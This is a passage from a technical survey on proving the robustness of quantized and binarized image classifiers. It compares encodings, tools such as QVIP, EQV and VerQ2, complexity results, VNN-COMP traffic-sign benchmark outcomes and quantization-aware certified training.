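- **Shorter bit-vectors.** The older encoding leaves room for the largest conceivable sum, which takes 19 bits for 64 products of 6-bit numbers. If the sum provably stays between −100 and 400, 10 bits are enough.
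- **Shared multiplications.** If one connection multiplies x by 3 and another multiplies it by 6, the second product is the first one shifted left by one place. The method goes through the outgoing weights of each neuron in order of size and looks for an earlier product that it can copy, negate or shift. Matches are common at low bit-widths. Six-bit weights have only 64 possible values, so 64 weights drawn evenly from them would contain only about 41 different ones.

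Henzinger and colleagues tested the new method on two 6-bit classifiers trained with simulated rounding, one for MNIST and one for Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). On MNIST, it settled all 99 images at a radius of 1 grey level and 54 of 97 at a radius of 4, compared with 92 and 1 for the older encoding. On Fashion-MNIST, it settled 76 of 87 images at radius 1 and 18 of 44 at radius 4, compared with 44 and 0 for the older encoding.

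The median time on MNIST fell from 8,803 seconds to 5, and the paper bases its claim of a speed-up of three orders of magnitude on this drop. Part of the speed-up came from switching to a newer SAT solver, CaDiCaL, inside Boolector. A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, and Boolector uses one for the hard part of its work. With CaDiCaL, the old encoding took 2,798 seconds, so the simplifications themselves account for a factor of about 560. That figure may well be too low, since the medians include only settled images and the new method settled many harder ones.

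Removing dead branches, which reduces the number of case distinctions, produced nearly all of the improvement. With every technique, the method settled 318 of the 391 MNIST images. It settled 316 without shared multiplications and 315 without shorter bit-vectors, but only 88 without the removal of dead branches. Henzinger and colleagues suggest that sharing multiplications and shortening bit-vectors create extra links between variables, which hamper the quick search that Boolector runs before its slower complete method.

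### Rounding as a linear constraint

An ILP solver accepts only linear constraints, and dividing by 2ᶠ and dropping the remainder is not a linear operation. It becomes one with the help of an integer variable. If x is the sum before the division, the rounded result is the only integer y with

y ≤ x/2ᶠ and x/2ᶠ < y + 1.

In the neuron from the previous case, x was 156 and F was 4. Since 156/16 is 9.75, only y = 9 satisfies both conditions. ILP solvers usually don't support strict inequalities, but x is also an integer, so x < 16·(y + 1) can be written as x ≤ 16y + 15. For rounding to the nearest integer, both limits move by one half.

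Clipping still needs an encoding. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *QVIP*, presented the first ILP method for networks with many bits per value, and they handle rounding and clipping together. For every value t that a neuron can output, they introduce a variable v_t that is either 0 or 1. Four constraints per neuron are then enough:

- The variables v_t add up to 1, so the solver has to choose exactly one value.
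- The output y is the sum of all t·v_t, which is the chosen value.
- Two inequalities require the unrounded result to be at least t − 0.5 and less than t + 0.5 for the chosen t. The lowest value has no lower limit and the highest has no upper limit, which does the clipping.

A 6-bit neuron can output 64 values, so it needs 64 such variables. Interval bound propagation removes most of them. In an example from the paper, a neuron computes (9x₁ − 20x₂)/16, where x₁ lies between 6 and 14 and x₂ between 0 and 6. The result is at most 126/16 = 7.875, which rounds to 8. Its lowest value is negative, which clipping turns into 0. The neuron therefore needs only nine variables, for the values from 0 to 8.

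Zhang and colleagues solved these constraints with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. On Henzinger and colleagues' MNIST classifier, QVIP settled all 391 images in about 17 minutes on one processor thread. The simplified bit-vector method settled 315 of them within a limit of two hours per image. Those 315 took 2.4 hours in total with the bit-vector method and 14 seconds with QVIP. On the Fashion-MNIST classifier, QVIP settled all but one of 264 images, and neither tool could settle the last one in 24 hours.

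Zhang and colleagues suspect that the bit-vector formulas are slow because they contain so many if-then-else expressions. Another likely reason for the speed difference is that an ILP solver can temporarily drop the requirement that variables be whole numbers. The remaining linear program is quick to solve, and its solution gives a bound that can rule out many cases at once.

The size of the classifier in this comparison is uncertain. Henzinger and colleagues describe hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons and 52,650 parameters, which is the correct count for that architecture. Zhang and colleagues reused the trained network but list only one hidden layer, of 64 neurons. They also trained a 6-bit network with hidden layers of 64 and 32. On that network, the bit-vector method settled 42% of the images at radius 1 and none at radius 3, compared with 100% and 73% on the reused network. This suggests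 that the reused network has one hidden layer, although networks of the same shape can also differ greatly in how hard they are to verify.

QVIP also had difficulty with the second hidden layer. Even with 28 threads, it settled all images at radius 1 but only 24.5% at radius 4.

### Why more bits can make a proof easier

The first bit-vector method became much slower as the bit-width grew, but Zhang and colleagues found almost the opposite. The table gives their results for MNIST networks with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, with a limit of two hours per image. The times are averages over the settled images.

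| Bits | Radius 2 | Radius 10 | Radius 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% (277 s) | 33% (1,546 s) | 89% (550 s) |
| 6 | 96% (334 s) | 10% (1,137 s) | 74% (952 s) |
| 8 | 100% (0.3 s) | 100% (3 s) | 74% (513 s) |
| 10 | 100% (0.6 s) | 100% (1.6 s) | 100% (569 s) |

An image is hardest to verify when the tested radius is close to the largest one at which the network is robust for that image. At much smaller radii, the margin is large enough for loose bounds to prove robustness, and at much larger radii, adversarial examples are so plentiful that the solver soon finds one. The 8-bit and 10-bit networks stayed robust at larger radii than the others, so they were still easy to verify at a radius of 10.

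Zhang and colleagues conclude that more bits can greatly improve robustness when training simulates the rounding, even though accuracy hardly changes (between 96.8% and 97.6% for all twelve of their MNIST networks). Giacobbe and colleagues had seen robustness rise and fall irregularly with the bit-width, but they rounded one network after training, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained a separate network for each bit-width. The improvement held for three architectures, but with only one trained network for each combination of architecture and bit-width, it may partly depend on the particular training recipe.

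### The largest robust radius

A verifier normally checks robustness at one given radius. QVIP can also find the largest radius at which the classifier is robust around a given image, which is more useful for comparing two networks. Zhang and colleagues found that having the ILP solver maximise the radius directly works only for small networks.

QVIP uses binary search to find the largest radius at which a network is robust. This works because a network that is robust at one radius is also robust at every smaller one. Suppose the largest radius is 9. QVIP first checks radius 1, where the network is robust, and then 10, where it is not. If the network were robust at 10, the search would continue with 20, 30 and so on. QVIP then repeatedly halves the remaining range, checking 5, 7, 8 and 9, and finds that the network is robust at all four. Since 10 has already failed, the answer is 9, found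 in six calls to the verifier. The search ends because a quantized input changes in whole steps, whereas a real-valued model would always have another radius in between to check.

With a two-hour limit per image, QVIP found the radius for 68 of 100 MNIST images on a 6-bit network and 59 on a 4-bit network, both with one hidden layer of 64 neurons. Each solved image took about 17 minutes. The average radius was 9 grey levels for the 6-bit network and 5 for the 4-bit one. These averages exclude the unsolved images, which differed in number between the networks, so the difference in average radius is only approximate.

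### Keeping easy images away from the solver

The networks discussed so far use a simple number format in which every scale is a power of two. PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, allows arbitrary scales and zero points, and the scale of the weights can differ from one neuron to the next. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents EQV, a tool for this format. EQV first tries two methods that need less computation and calls the ILP solver only when both fail.

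One of them is interval analysis with Marabou, an existing verifier for real-valued networks. Marabou can handle ReLU but not rounding or clipping, so Huang and colleagues express both in terms that it can handle. Rounding changes a number by at most one half, so they widen the limits by one half on each side. Clipping to the range from l to u becomes two ReLUs:

a = l + ReLU(x − l), and then y = u − ReLU(u − a).

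With l = 0 and u = 255, an input of 300 gives a = 300 and y = 255 − 0 = 255. An input of 106 gives a = 106 and y = 255 − 149 = 106, and an input of −20 gives a = 0 and y = 255 − 255 = 0. If the resulting bounds keep the margin above zero, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the bounds still show that some neurons are always or never clipped, which simplifies the ILP problem.

The other method that takes little compute is a gradient-guided search for an adversarial example. Rounding normally makes the gradient zero, so the search uses a copy of the network with a modified rounding step. This step outputs the rounded value, but the gradient calculation treats it as if it returned its input unchanged. A wrong gradient can't cause a wrong verdict, because EQV confirms that a picture is misclassified by running the network on it.

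The ILP encoding is also more compact than QVIP's. It uses two inequalities for rounding and a few 0-or-1 variables for clipping, whereas QVIP needs one variable for every possible output. Both encodings round a tie such as 2.5 up to 3, so the proofs assume the device does the same.

Interval analysis and gradient search help at different radii. With a limit of 300 seconds per image, the ILP solver alone ran out of time on 94 of 100 images for a small convolutional network at radius 4. Adding interval analysis allowed it to settle all 100. For a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons at radius 16, 99 images remained unresolved with or without interval analysis, but gradient search reduced this to 50. Running the solver-based methods on 20 threads improved the results by less than 10%.

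Huang and colleagues report large gains over QVIP. On networks with one hidden layer of 100 neurons at radius 4, QVIP ran out of time on 30 of 100 images and EQV on none. However, QVIP doesn't support PyTorch's format, so they had to use networks with different weights for the two tools, and they call the comparison "only intended for reference". That caution is justified, because in Zhang and colleagues' own experiments on an 8-bit MNIST network of the same shape at the same radius, QVIP settled every image, taking 0.26 seconds on average with 28 threads. Differences in the weights and the set-up can evidently matter as much as the choice of tool.

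### The scale reached so far

The table compares the three methods, all on images of 28 by 28 pixels. Each range covers all the bit-widths and radii in its row. EQV's average times count an unsettled image as 300 seconds, while the other averages leave out unsettled images.

| Method | Images | Hidden neurons | Bits | Radii | Share settled | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified bit-vectors | MNIST | 64, perhaps also 32 | 6 | 1–4 | 56–100% | 90 s |
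| Simplified bit-vectors | Fashion-MNIST | 64, perhaps also 32 | 6 | 1–4 | 41–87% | 49 s |
| QVIP, one thread | MNIST | As in the first row | 6 | 1–4 | 100% | 2.6 s |
| QVIP, one thread | Fashion-MNIST | As in the second row | 6 | 1–4 | 98–100% | 12 s |
| QVIP, 28 threads | MNIST | 100 | 4–10 | 2–30 | 28–100% | 0.03–1,107 s |
| QVIP, 28 threads | MNIST | 64 and 32 | 4–10 | 2–30 | 4–100% | 0.3–3,658 s |
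| EQV | MNIST | 100 | 8 | 4–16 | 83–100% | 1–77 s |
| EQV | MNIST | 512 and 512 | 8 | 4–16 | 8–85% | 76–294 s |
| EQV | MNIST | Convolutional, 4 channels | 8 | 4–16 | 89–100% | 2–47 s |

EQV's largest network has about 670,000 parameters. Huang and colleagues describe it as more than twice the size of the largest that earlier methods could handle. Compared with QVIP, this is true if the 784 input pixels are counted as neurons, which gives EQV's network 1,818 and QVIP's largest 894. Without the pixels, EQV's has 1,034 and QVIP's has 110, so the progress is greater than the claim suggests. But the claim leaves out a 6-bit convolutional network with 2,238 neurons, which Giacobbe and colleagues had already verified for most images against changes of one or two grey levels.

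The larger network is also near the limit of what EQV can verify. With 30 minutes per image, EQV proved robustness for 88 of 100 images at radius 4, refuted it for one and left 11 undecided. At radius 8 it left 82 undecided. By comparison, verifiers for real-valued models decide most cases on colour-image networks with several million parameters, though at smaller radii.

### Counting the misclassified inputs

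A single adversarial example refutes robustness, but it doesn't show how many the neighbourhood contains. In *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, Downing, Eiers and colleagues present VerQ2, a tool that counts the adversarial examples. They measure robustness as the share of inputs in the neighbourhood that the network classifies correctly.

VerQ2 goes through the network neuron by neuron and splits the problem into three cases at each one, depending on whether the result is clipped at the bottom, clipped at the top or not clipped. It drops combinations of cases that no input can produce. For each remaining combination, it describes the matching inputs with linear constraints over integers, handling rounding as the ILP methods do, and counts how many of those inputs the network misclassifies.

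The count can distinguish networks that get the same result from an ordinary verifier. Downing and colleagues trained two networks to detect Parkinson's disease from 22 measurements of a patient's voice. For one patient, they let two measurements vary freely, which gave a neighbourhood of 1,089 inputs. Neither network was robust, but one misclassified 12 of these inputs and the other 273. However, the network with 12 errors was less robust on average over 11 such neighbourhoods, at 0.904 compared with 0.954 for the other. The better choice therefore depends on whether this one patient or the average matters more.

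Exact counts are hard to obtain when many inputs are misclassified. In 160 tests on the voice data, with 11 measurements varying and billions of inputs per neighbourhood, VerQ2 gave an exact count in 119. In 114 of these the count was zero, which an ordinary robustness proof would also have established. In the other 41 tests it could only give a minimum number of misclassified inputs. Downing and colleagues found that the quickest way to count the errors was to have an SMT solver find one misclassified input, exclude it and search for the next, which is slow when there are many. Two general programs for counting integer solutions couldn't handle even simple cases within an hour.

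When VerQ2 does finish, it can find errors that random sampling would probably miss. In one neighbourhood it counted exactly 374 misclassified inputs among 2.95 billion. A million random samples would have had only about a 12% chance of including any of them.

Downing and colleagues tested VerQ2 only on small tabular datasets, with 8-bit values and 4 to 30 inputs. An MNIST neighbourhood is far larger, even at a radius of one grey level, so listing its errors one at a time would be impractical unless they were extremely rare. The share of inputs classified correctly is also a better measure of robustness to random noise than to attack, since an attacker needs only one error.

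### Is the quantized problem harder in theory?

Henzinger and colleagues suspected that exact verification of quantized networks is slow for a fundamental reason, and they proved that the problem is PSPACE-hard. This means that it is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory, however long it takes. Verifying real-valued ReLU networks is NP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. PSPACE includes all of NP, and most researchers believe that it also includes much harder problems.

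The proof depends on numbers with extremely many bits. It translates logical statements with "for all" and "there is" into questions about networks. One such statement is "for all a and b there is a c that is true exactly when a and b differ". The variables a and b have four combinations of values, so the network uses four-bit numbers, with one bit for each combination. It always outputs 0101 for a and 0011 for b. The output for c comes from a free input, whose bits give the value of c for each combination. The specification compares the three numbers bit by bit, which checks all four combinations at once. The input 0110 satisfies the specification, so the statement is true.

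With 100 variables after "for all", each number would need 2¹⁰⁰ bits, more than any device could store. The construction still counts as efficient because writing the *width* 2¹⁰⁰ in binary takes only 101 digits.

*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) identifies which parts of this set-up make verification difficult. It distinguishes networks that are already quantized from those whose exact weights are paired with a separately specified bit-width. It also distinguishes linear specifications, which consist of linear inequalities, from bit-vector specifications, which can refer to individual bits.

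| Network | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rational numbers | NP-complete | Not considered |
| Already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Separate bit-width in binary, fixed-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Separate bit-width in binary, floating-point with a fixed exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Separate bit-width in binary, any floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, exact class unknown |

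In the second row, the classifier is already quantized. If it violates its specification, it does so on some input whose numbers have no more bits than the network's format allows. That input is short, and running the network on it is quick, so the problem is in NP. It is also as hard as any problem in NP, because a small network with no parameters more precise than 1/2 can evaluate a logical formula, and almost any integer format can represent those parameters exactly.

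Local robustness also falls under the second row, because the limits on the pixels are linear and so is the condition that a particular wrong class scores higher than the right one. The verifier can check this condition for each wrong class in turn. Deciding whether an 8-bit classifier is robust around an image is therefore NP-complete, as it is for the real-valued model.

PSPACE-hardness requires both a bit-vector specification and a bit-width given separately in binary. In their introduction, Alsmann and colleagues attribute the hardness to the specification language alone, but their result for already quantized networks shows that the language alone isn't enough. Giving the width in binary makes sense when a supplier delivers a network and recommends a bit-width for running it. When someone verifies a network on the hardware where it already runs, each bit of the width is a physical part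 of a register, so the width can't be exponentially larger than the description of the system.

Alsmann and colleagues also show that the fixed-point case is in PSPACE. They build an automaton that reads all the inputs and outputs of the network one bit at a time, starting with the lowest bit. It stores its position, the carries from the additions and a few guesses about rounding and active ReLUs, which takes little memory even for very wide numbers. The method fails for general floating-point numbers, because adding two numbers with different exponents requires shifting one of them, possibly by an enormous number of places. The result for linear specifications with a separate bit-width seems less secure, because its brief proof relies on a theorem about exact linear programs without spelling out the effect of rounding.

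Henzinger and colleagues presented their theorem as a partial explanation of why existing tools were slow, but noted that their specification logic was stronger than most practical properties require. The newer results show that the theorem doesn't explain why robustness proofs at 6 or 8 bits take so long.

### Why equal complexity does not mean equal running time

Alsmann and colleagues infer that sound tools for quantized networks are feasible "without any asymptotic overhead" compared with real-valued solvers. NP-completeness doesn't support such a strong conclusion. It means that the quantized and real-valued verification problems can be translated into each other in polynomial time, but the translation may make the problem larger. If a solver needs 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n, and the translation increases the size from n to n², the solver then needs 2 to the power n² steps. For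 n = 10, the number of steps rises from about a thousand to more than 10³⁰.

Quantized networks also leave harder subproblems after a verifier splits the problem into cases. In a real-valued network, fixing which ReLUs are active leaves a linear program over real numbers. There may be very many of these, but each can be solved in polynomial time. Fixing which neurons are clipped in a quantized network still leaves a rounded integer in every other neuron, so each case is an integer linear program, and solving those is itself NP-hard.

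Rounding also loosens the bounds. When the network rounds to the nearest integer, a linear bound that leaves out the rounding steps can be off by up to one half at each neuron. These errors add up from layer to layer, and splitting on ReLU doesn't remove them.

Huang and colleagues verified four MNIST networks before and after quantization, and more images remained undecided for the quantized versions. They also report that quantized networks resist attacks better above a certain radius, but they count every undecided image as resistant. The apparent advantage may therefore come from images the verifier failed to decide.

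Some of the gap is probably because exact tools for quantized networks are newer. Real-valued verifiers have had years of competition and can run on graphics processors, while the exact quantized tools described here rely on general-purpose solvers. Using bounds from a real-valued verifier helped EQV most at small radii, and tighter bounds that account for rounding could settle more images before the solver starts.

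## A traffic-sign classifier with one-bit weights

At 6 or 8 bits, each neuron can output 64 or 256 values, and an exact verifier has to account for all of them. In a binarized network, weights and activations (the values that neurons pass on) are either +1 or −1, so each fits in one bit, and a verifier can treat most of the network as a problem in true-or-false logic. In *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks*, Postovan and Erașcu (2023) contributed three binarized road-sign classifiers to that year's VNN-COMP.

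### Three networks for 43 kinds of sign

The networks sort photographs into the 43 classes of the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a standard dataset. In *Architecturing Binarized Neural Networks for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023), the same authors had compared many designs to find accurate networks with few parameters, partly to make verification easier. They took the two most accurate designs from that study and added a third in which every parameter is binary.

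| Image size | Input values | Binary parameters | Real parameters | Size in memory | Size with 32-bit weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 1,772,896 | 2,368 | 226 KiB | 6,932 KiB | 96.45% |
| 48 × 48 | 6,912 | 904,288 | 832 | 114 KiB | 3,533 KiB | 95.28% |
| 30 × 30 | 2,700 | 1,005,584 | 0 | 123 KiB | 3,932 KiB | 81.54% |

The accuracies are for German signs. Among foreign signs that have a German counterpart, the first two networks classified about 88% of the Belgian ones and 82 to 84% of the Chinese ones correctly.

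For each network, Postovan and Erașcu picked three test images at random and asked about local robustness at radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 brightness levels (out of 255). This gives 45 cases across the three networks. Each case has a time limit of eight minutes, so the limits add up to the six hours that the competition allows per benchmark.

### Counting matches instead of multiplying

The product of two numbers that are each +1 or −1 is +1 if they are equal and −1 if they differ. So if two lists of n such numbers agree in m places, their dot product (the sum of the place-by-place products) is m − (n − m) = 2m − n. For example, (+1, −1, +1, +1) and (+1, +1, +1, −1) agree in 2 of 4 places, so their dot product is 2·2 − 4 = 0. A processor can compute the dot product without multiplication by storing the numbers as bits, comparing dozens of pairs in one step and counting the matches.

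A binarized neuron outputs +1 if its total reaches a threshold and −1 otherwise. The total in the example is 0, so if the threshold is also 0, the output depends on whether the software defines the sign of 0 as +1. A proof has to use the same convention as the device.

Many binarized networks also use batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's total y with four constants fixed in training. Kovásznai, Kiss and Mlinkó (2023), in *Formal verification for quantized neural networks*, show how to absorb these constants into the threshold. The rescaled total is γ(y − μ)/σ + β, where σ is positive. If γ is positive too, the result is at least 0 exactly when

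y ≥ μ − βσ/γ.

With μ = 1.3, σ = 2, γ = 0.5 and β = −0.2, this means y ≥ 2.1. A neuron with nine inputs has y = 2m − 9, so m must be at least 5.55. Since m is a whole number, the neuron outputs +1 exactly when at least 6 of its 9 inputs match their weights. (If γ is negative, "at least" becomes "at most".)

### From a count to a formula

The weights are constants, so "input j matches its weight" means "xⱼ is true" if the weight is +1 and "xⱼ is false" if it is −1. The neuron's output o is true exactly when at least k of these n statements hold. Logicians call this a cardinality constraint.

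A SAT solver usually expects clauses, which are lists of statements of which at least one must be true. Suppose a neuron has three match statements, a, b and c, and needs two of them. At least two are true exactly when every pair contains a true one, and at most one is true exactly when every pair contains a false one. This gives six clauses:

- If o is true: (not o, or a, or b), (not o, or a, or c), (not o, or b, or c).
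- If o is false: (o, or not a, or not b), (o, or not a, or not c), (o, or not b, or not c).

Listing all the combinations is infeasible for larger neurons. With 100 inputs and k = 50, the first group alone would have about 10²⁹ clauses. A standard remedy is to add helper variables that count step by step. Let r(i, j) mean that at least j of the first i statements are true. Then r(i, j) holds exactly when either r(i − 1, j) holds or both statement i and r(i − 1, j − 1) hold. This needs about n·k = 5,000 helper variables, with a few short clauses each.

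Comparing the scores of two classes also requires only counting. Where both classes have the same weight, the input adds the same amount to both scores, so these places don't affect the comparison. Where the weights differ, the input matches exactly one of them. If the weights differ in d places, class A scores at least as high as class B exactly when the input matches A's weights in at least d/2 of those places.

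In *Verifying properties of binarized deep neural networks* (2018), Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues combined a Boolean encoding of this kind with a search that uses failed candidates to narrow down the remaining ones. According to Postovan and Erașcu, the method scaled to medium-sized networks, but these had no convolutional layers and classified only MNIST digits, and no tool was released. In *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess shrank the formula by reusing counts between neurons in the same layer. If two neurons have the same weights on 30 of their inputs, the formula can count the matches among those 30 once and use the result for both neurons.

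In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) modified a SAT solver to handle cardinality constraints directly instead of translating them into clauses, and trained networks with a method that favours few connections and low thresholds. They verified convolutional classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and reported that this was hundreds to thousands of times faster than exact verification of real-valued networks with the same architectures.

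The traffic-sign networks are much less convenient because they are not sparse. The parameter count of the 30 × 30 network is consistent with two small convolutional layers, with 12,544 and 23,328 outputs, and a final layer that connects all 23,328 outputs to each of the 43 classes. If the weights of two classes differ in half of those positions, the step-by-step counter needs about 68 million helper variables for that pair. More compact encodings exist, but the formula would still be large.

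Cardinality constraints can also encode networks whose values have a few more levels. Kovásznai and colleagues use one bit per threshold and set it to 1 if the value reaches that threshold. With the five levels −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, the value 0 becomes 1100 and 0.5 becomes 1110. If the weights are −1, 0 or +1, every neuron is again a cardinality constraint. An 8-bit value would need 255 such bits, so ILP methods that handle rounding with a few inequalities are better suited to 8-bit networks.

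They tried this on an MNIST network with layers of 200, 100 and 100 neurons and an accuracy of 91%. For 20 correctly classified images and maximum changes of 1, 3 and 5 per pixel, the solver found an adversarial example every time, except for one image on which it reached the 20-minute time limit. The solver performed well, but no case was shown to be robust, so the test can't support the hope of Kovásznai and colleagues that extra levels would make networks more robust than binarized ones.

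### Real numbers at both ends

Postovan and Erașcu do not binarize the input image, because doing so reduces accuracy drastically. The first layer therefore adds and subtracts full pixel values. If these are integers from 0 to 255, the sum is exact, and a solver can handle it with a few more bits or with integer constraints. But if the software first scales the pixels to fractions between 0 and 1, it adds floating-point numbers, and the last digits of the sum can depend on the order of addition.

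An error in the last digit usually stays small in a ReLU network, but a step function can turn it into a change of sign. If a total is 0.0000001 on one machine and −0.0000001 on another, the neuron outputs +1 on the first and −1 on the second, which shifts every total it feeds into by 2. VNN-COMP's tolerance of 0.0001 applies to the final scores, so it can't absorb an error that has already grown this way.

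Batch normalization creates the same problem when a total lies almost exactly on the threshold. Here there is a simple way out. A neuron with n binary inputs has only n + 1 possible totals, so the verifier can run the device's own normalization on each of them and record the sign. This doesn't help with a last layer that has real-valued weights. Its scores are no longer counts, and comparing them requires real or floating-point arithmetic in addition to the Boolean formula. (Jia and Rinard have separately shown that floating-point error can undermine a finished proof.)

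*An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2021) handles networks that mix binarized and ordinary layers. It adds the sign function to Marabou, the verifier for real-valued networks that EQV also uses. Amir, Wu and colleagues verified a Fashion-MNIST classifier of this mixed kind, but Postovan and Erașcu point out that the classifier's accuracy was only 70.97%.

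### Why a step defeats bounds made for ReLU

Suppose a neuron's input lies between −0.1 and 0.1. For ReLU, verifiers enclose the function in a slanted band with a slope of 0.5 and a height of 0.05. If a smaller radius narrows the input range to ±0.01, the height falls to 0.005. Bound propagation therefore works well at small radii, where the bounds are tight.

A step function's output jumps from −1 to +1 at zero, so any two straight lines that enclose it are at least 2 apart there, however narrow the input range. The verifier can use flat lines at −1 and +1, which don't depend on the input, or it can tilt them. The steepest useful slope is 20 for an input range of ±0.1 and 200 for ±0.01, and such steep slopes magnify any looseness in the bounds from earlier layers. Once many neurons are unstable, the bounds on the next layer's totals cover nearly every possible value.

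In the 30 × 30 network, each first-layer neuron adds or subtracts 27 colour values. Even a radius of 1 can change this total by up to 27, so any neuron whose total lies within 27 of zero may flip. Such totals are probably common in smooth parts of a picture, where positive and negative terms nearly cancel.

Splitting an unstable neuron into two cases removes the problem for that neuron, since its output is then constant in each case, but there may be thousands of unstable neurons. Tools also took time to support such splits. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) reports that α,β-CROWN applied branch and bound only to ReLU networks until its 2023 version. α,β-CROWN required the optimiser Gurobi for the traffic-sign benchmark, which suggests that bound propagation alone was not enough.

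### Forty-five cases and no proofs

Postovan and Erașcu report that no tool from the 2022 competition could handle these networks. Several tools could in 2023 and 2026, but none proved any case. The table combines the final results from Brix and colleagues with those from Ladner and colleagues.

| Year | Tool | Proved | Refuted | Penalized | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | α,β-CROWN | 0 | 42 | 0 | 3 |
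| 2023 | Marabou | 0 | 19 | 0 | 26 |
| 2023 | PyRAT | 0 | 8 | 0 | 37 |
| 2023 | NeuralSAT | 0 | 0 | 35 | 10 |
| 2026 | α,β-CROWN | 0 | 36 | 0 | 9 |
| 2026 | Vibecheck | 0 | 22 | 0 | 23 |
| 2026 | PyRAT | 0 | 1 | 0 | 44 |

(Vibecheck is a new verifier that researchers at Stony Brook University created with an AI coding assistant. It came second overall in 2026.)

The column is empty largely because most of the properties were false. No tool could have proved more than 3 of the 45 cases in 2023, or more than 9 in 2026. Nine cases in each set have a radius of 1, which means each colour value can change by at most one level out of 255. α,β-CROWN must have refuted at least six of those nine in 2023, so changes this small were enough to change the classification in at least six of the nine combinations of image and network.

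Some of these violations may be less serious than they seem. The images were chosen at random, and if the specification names the true class, any image the network already misreads violates the property at all five radii without being changed. The 30 × 30 network has about a 46% chance of misreading at least one of three random images. The specification also counts a tie with another class as a violation, and ties are more likely when the scores are whole numbers. It also treats pixels as real numbers, so a counterexample may contain a pixel value such as 24.3, which a bit-precise check over integer pixels would exclude.

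The 2023 results also depend heavily on the scoring rules. Postovan and Erašcu's paper gives an earlier version of the results, in which α,β-CROWN had 39 accepted counterexamples and 3 penalties, Marabou 18 and 1, PyRAT 7 and 1, and NeuralSAT 31 and 4. Marabou came first in that version with 30 points, and α,β-CROWN had −60. For each tool, accepted answers and penalties add up to the same total as in the final results, so the organisers apparently rescored the same answers. Brix and colleagues attribute NeuralSAT's 35 penalties to constraints that it misread in a different benchmark, but their detailed results list all 35 under this one.

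The 2026 organisers no longer allowed any tolerance on the pixel limits, and the test images may have changed, so the drop from 42 refutations to 36 doesn't show that α,β-CROWN got worse.

### Easier proofs, but of a different classifier

The best evidence that one-bit networks are easier to verify comes from Jia and Rinard, who trained theirs to be easy to verify. The traffic-sign benchmark neither confirms nor refutes this claim, because it contains hardly anything to prove and none of the tools in the table is designed to turn the network into cardinality constraints.

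It is also hard to tell how much accuracy is lost by making the network fully binary. The all-binary network is 15 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three, but it also takes smaller images and has a simpler design. The 2,368 real parameters in the best network take up only 9 KiB, so keeping a few real numbers uses little memory, although it makes an exact encoding harder to get right.

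The practical obstacle for most devices is that 8 bits is the usual format. A manufacturer who wants the simpler logic has to choose binarization before training and then ship the binarized classifier itself, whatever its accuracy and robustness.

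## Training a quantized classifier so that its robustness can be proved

A manufacturer who stays with 8 bits can make verification easier by changing the training instead of the arithmetic. Most exact verifiers check the robustness of networks trained for accuracy. In *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022) instead train an 8-bit network on its own worst-case bounds, a method they call QA-IBP. The same idea dominates certified training (training for provable robustness) of real-valued models. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes interval bound propagation as the core of all recent leading methods.

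### Passing an interval through rounding and clipping

QA-IBP passes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron through the integer network. In each layer, it rewrites the limits as a centre μ and a radius r, because a graphics processor can then handle the weighted sums as two ordinary matrix multiplications:

μ = Σⱼ wⱼ·μⱼ + b and r = Σⱼ |wⱼ|·rⱼ.

Suppose a neuron has weights of 5 and −3 and a bias of 2, and its first input lies between 10 and 14 and its second between 4 and 6. The input centres are 12 and 5, and the radii are 2 and 1. The sum has a centre of 60 − 15 + 2 = 47 and a radius of 10 + 3 = 13, so it lies between 34 and 60. Dividing by 8 gives 4.25 to 7.5, and rounding down gives 4 to 7.

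Rounding and clipping never reverse the order of two numbers, so applying them to the two ends of an interval gives the exact new limits. The same holds for any activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU or the sigmoid. Rounding down can widen an interval ([2.9, 3.1] becomes [2, 3]) or shrink it to a single value ([3.1, 3.9] becomes 3), but it adds no slack to the limits. The slack comes from the weighted sums, as it does for real-valued models.

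At the output, the training loss measures how far the bounds are from a proof. If l is the lower limit for the correct class and uᵢ is the upper limit for a wrong class i, the loss is

L = Σᵢ max(0, uᵢ − l).

With l = 40 and upper limits of 35, 44 and 52 for three wrong classes, the loss is 0 + 4 + 12 = 16. If every uᵢ is below l, the network is provably robust at that image.

### Training when the gradient is zero

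Training normally uses the gradient of the loss to decide which way to change each weight. Rounding makes that gradient zero almost everywhere, which hampers training just as it hampers attacks. If a small change to a weight moves a neuron's value from 2.3 to 2.301, the rounded value is still 2, so the loss doesn't change and the gradient for that weight is zero.

Lechner and colleagues ignore rounding when they calculate gradients, as EQV's attack search does, but keep it in the forward pass. Small updates can then add up in a high-precision copy of each weight until its rounded value changes. The gradient is inexact, which may harm training, but this can't produce a false proof because the bounds come from the forward pass.

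Training starts with 5,000 ordinary steps, since bounds for an untrained network would be useless. Lechner and colleagues then gradually increase the radius from 0 to 4 grey levels, over a total of 5 million steps on one graphics processor.

### Splitting until one picture is left

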